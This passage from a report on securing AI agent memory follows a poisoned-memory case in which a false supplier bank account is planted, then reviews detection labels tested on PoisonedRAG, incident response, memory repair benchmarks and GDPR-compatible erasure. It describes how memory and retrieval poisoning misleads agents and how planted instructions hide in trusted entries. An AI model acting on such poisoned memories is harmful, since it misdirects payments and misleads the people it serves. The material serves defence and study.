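The weight stays between 0.1 and 3.0. From a weight of 1, one bad outcome lowers it to 0.86, and twelve in a row lower it to 0.1. That pace suits advice that has gradually become less useful, but it is much too slow for a false bank account, where the first bad outcome is a lost payment. The labels therefore matter more in that case.

To test the labels, the study took 100 questions from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on systems that answer from a library of text. Each question came with five passages written to produce a chosen false answer. The system picked five passages from a pool of genuine and poisoned ones and gave them to GPT-5.5, which answered the question. The study compared four versions of the system on the same pools.

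| Version | Sets of five with poison in them, under attack | Correct answers, no attack | Correct answers, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels ignored | 94 of 100 | 71% | 40% |
| Stored labels used | 0 of 100 | 68% | 65% |
| Plus a check for lures aimed at the current question | 0 of 100 | 68% | 71% |
| Plus withholding of suspect text | 0 of 100 | 69% | 69% |

The labels clearly removed the poison. They may also have lowered accuracy by three points when there was no attack, but the table suggests that this is noise. The second and third versions gave the model the same prompts in all 200 cases, yet their accuracy under attack differed by six points. The fourth version's extra step was never triggered, because nothing was left to withhold after the labels were applied.

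The result is weak evidence about other attacks, because the author tuned the detector on these same 100 questions. The study shows that good labels work, but not that the detector would produce them for an attack it wasn't tuned on. The detector looks for several passages, saved in one session, that open with the same unusual question-like wording. In an earlier run on the same material, it wrongly labelled only 4 of 18,808 clean memories, but it left the first passage of each poisoned group unverified until more arrived. The false bank account appears in a single note with no such wording, so the note would presumably stay unverified until somebody called the supplier.

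Each question also had a pool of only about 100 genuine passages, compared with 2.7 million texts in the original attack. Only the system's author reviewed the answers, after a search for independent reviewers found none. The author marked 200 answers from the earlier run without seeing which were under attack, and agreed with the judge model on 193. In the other seven cases, the author marked the answer correct and the judge did not. This weakens the accuracy figures somewhat, but it doesn't affect the drop from 94 to 0, which a program can count by comparing passage identifiers.

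### When the company finds the poison months later

Suppose the supplier denies changing banks on 20 September. The blocked payment may not have been the false account's first effect. A sensible response runs in this order:

1. *Suspend and copy.* Remove the entry from retrieval and save it with its parents, labels and logs.
2. *Date it.* The timestamps show that the memory existed by 11:00 on 12 January. It could have existed earlier, so the review should start from the time the mail server received the email.
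3. *Find and quarantine the descendants.* Follow the parent links forward, and keep whatever they lead to for investigators but out of the agent's reach.
4. *Review past actions.* List every occasion when the software delivered any of these entries to the model, then check the payments, messages and files that followed.
5. *Rebuild and test.* Rewrite the useful notes from clean sources, then repeat the request that exposed the problem.

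The entry should be quarantined and its lineage recorded before anything is deleted, as the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends, because the repair could otherwise destroy the evidence of what happened. The survey also notes that recovery covers only the descendants somebody found, so the incident report should name any backups or other stores that nobody could inspect.

Not everything derived from a faulty memory is itself faulty. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a repair method that traces what depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support, and repeats only the steps that affect the agent's last answer. They tested it on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases in which someone had already identified the faulty memory. A repair counted as successful if the new answer contained all the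 expected facts and none of the false ones. They then asked the last question again with the repaired memory. The fourth column is the share repaired multiplied by the share that stayed repaired.

| Repair | Repaired at first | Of those, failed again | Repaired and stayed so | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| A language model decides what to fix | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
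| Trace dependencies, repeat selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace dependencies, repeat nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Selective tracing, which the paper presents as the best method, did best on the first answer. For repairs that last, repeating nearly every step did best, and selective tracing did slightly worse than letting a language model decide. Twenty-four model calls cost very little compared with a second fraudulent payment, so the accounts team should choose the thorough version. It can't repeat real payments, however. Wang and colleagues note that rollback repairs the agent's own records but can't undo an irreversible effect outside them, so somebody still has to call the bank.

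Their test also gives almost no evidence about quarantine. Of 143 derived memories that came under suspicion, the method judged 141 to have independent support, and it quarantined none. Its rule keeps a whole memory in use if even one source is unaffected, so a February note that combined the user's real limit with the false account could stay in use. For payment details, each claim should need its own support.

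Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is riskier. *MemSecBench* gave agents a general request to do this, without saying what was wrong. Averaged over 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, they removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they also kept all the required harmless memory in only 56.1%. The software around the model made a large difference. With the same model (GPT-5.5) and the same memory system (A-MEM), OpenClaw did both in 93% of cases and Hermes in 24%.

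The fraudster may have planted other memories that nobody has noticed. Munirathinam (2026), who proposes a common format for memory operations called *memorywire*, compared seven ways of cleaning a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score combined how much poison each method removed, how much useful memory it kept and whether the poison came back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64 out of 1, while a detector that looked only at content scored 0.036. Wiping the store was the only automatic method that removed instructions embedded in otherwise genuine entries from trusted sources. Munirathinam wrote both the format and the benchmark, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The paper's recommendation to quarantine embedded instructions until a person has looked at them seems right regardless.

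### Append-only history and the duty to erase

Keeping every suspect memory helps investigators, but some of those memories contain personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased "without undue delay", as *Forget the Lineage* quotes it. The EU AI Act, however, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, according to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit logs. MutMem can delete only its entire database, so it fits the recording duty much better than the erasure duty.

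There are three common ways to reconcile an append-only log with erasure.

| Method | What remains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tombstone: a marker that says an entry is gone | The marker and the log entry | The text may survive elsewhere |
| Delete the text, keep its hash | A log that still verifies | Somebody may guess a short text from its hash |
| Encrypt the text, then destroy the key | Unreadable text and a log that still verifies | A copy of the key or the plain text may survive |

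A *tombstone* records a deletion but doesn't carry it out. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) writes the tombstone, then has each of its three indexes remove its own entries and return a proof. The receipt records full erasure only if all three succeed. This process doesn't cover backups or copies on other machines. Similarly, in Munirathinam's format, an ordinary request to forget only hides the memory, and a GDPR request needs a separate "hard delete" setting.

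A log can delete old content and still preserve the order of its entries if it keeps their hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, clears old encrypted content and keeps each row with a hash of that content, so its chain of hashes still verifies. But a short text can be guessed from its hash. Trying all 100 million eight-digit account numbers, for example, takes only minutes. Hashing the text together with a long random value, and deleting that value along with the text, prevents this. MemLineage already does something similar, because its log holds a hash of the entry's identifier and signature, and the signature covers a random value.

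Destroying the key also makes copies unreadable in backups that the company can't edit. But *Agent Flight Recorder* computes each event's key from one key for the whole period, so deleting an event's key doesn't help as long as someone can recompute it. The paper leaves open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

None of these methods deals with what the agent has written since. Research on forgetting has mostly concerned model weights, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, and much less the spread of deletions through an agent's memory. *Forget the Lineage* addresses this with a system called Linera, which makes each memory's key depend on its parents' keys:

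- key of a source = F(S, its tag)
- key of a derived memory = KDF(its parents' keys, F(S, its tag))

S is the store's master secret, F computes a key from it, and KDF mixes several keys into one. To forget a source, the software alters S so that it can still compute every key except that source's. Every copy of every summary written from the source immediately becomes unreadable, and nobody has to find the copies. A memory's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory. This is MemLineage's rule with every weight set to 1.0.

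In the largest test, a small open model wrote memories from ten long conversations containing 71 planted secrets, such as door codes. After a request to forget the secrets, an attacker with every file and the current keys recovered 70 of them under ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had an independent key, and none with Linera. The 67 came from summaries into which the model had copied the secrets.

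The drawback is that forgetting a message also removes many harmless memories that depend on it. If a memory depends on f messages and users forget a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability about (1 − p)^f. For p = 1%, that is 96% for a memory based on four messages and 37% for one based on a hundred.

| How the model wrote memories | Derived memories lost when 1% of messages went | Answer score before | After | After rewriting |
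|---|---|---|---|---|
| From whole sessions and older summaries | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The score is F1 overlap with the correct answer, out of 100, on questions whose evidence survived. Writing from short passages was better even before any request to forget, so there is little reason not to do it.

Linera can't erase a fact that the user repeated in another message, or a copy that left the system earlier. A backup of the old master secret would undo the erasure, much as a forgotten backup of the January signing key let a thief forge memories. Deletion can also leave traces in a memory held as numbers inside a model. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, removed exchanges from such a memory, and an attack could still tell it from one that had never held them.

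After a complete erasure, the company can prove that a record existed in January and that it erased the record in October, but it can no longer prove what the record said. If a large payment depended on the record, the company should decide before erasing it what it may lawfully keep, and store the reason for the payment in a separate record with as little personal data as possible.

### The case for expiry and for storing less

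Deleting old memories avoids much of this work. A deleted memory can't mislead the agent or leak, and it needs no key history, renewed timestamp or testing against a new model. If unconfirmed claims from outside had expired after 90 days, the false account would have disappeared on 12 April, more than five months before the payment request. If every memory had the same limit, the agent would hold 1,800 memories in September instead of about 5,000, and somebody could realistically review them.

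Storing less in memory is an even stronger protection. The company has a supplier register, so the agent didn't need to remember an account number. A note to look up the account in the register works just as well and leaves no account number in memory for the fraudster to replace, although the register itself then needs protection.

Deleting memories doesn't always make an agent less useful. Hu and colleagues warn that a memory that grows without limit adds noise, slows retrieval and lets outdated facts interfere. They also note that many systems avoid deleting when storage is cheap, since a rarely used memory may still matter. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) proposes a fixed memory budget. When the store is full, the software removes clearly stale entries, merges repetitive ones, and then drops those with the least value for their size. If that doesn't free enough space, it removes sensitive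 entries of little use.

None of these works measures how much an age limit alone lowers answer quality. In the closest test, from *Forget the Lineage*, forgetting a random 10% of messages lowered the answer score from 31.8 to 26.6 with four-message passages. The test excluded questions whose evidence had been forgotten, so the full loss would be larger. Random deletion is also a poor model of expiry, which removes the oldest memories first.

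The user's £5,000 instruction is the strongest argument against a uniform limit. It would lapse after 90 days without anyone noticing, and the agent would become more dangerous. Software can also expire far more memories than intended. Munirathinam found that three of five memory systems treated an expiry request with no conditions as matching every memory.

The limit should therefore depend on the kind of memory. A company might start with something like this:

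| Kind of memory | Lifetime | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed claim from outside | 90 days | It leaves retrieval |
| Details held in an official register | Not stored | The agent looks them up each time |
| User's preference | One year | The agent asks again when it next matters |
| Limit or prohibition | No automatic end | The user reviews it once a year |

Munirathinam's format allows an expired memory to be archived instead of deleted, so that an investigator can still access it but the agent can't. The false account could then have become unavailable to the agent in April and still been available as evidence in September, if the law allowed the company to keep it that long.
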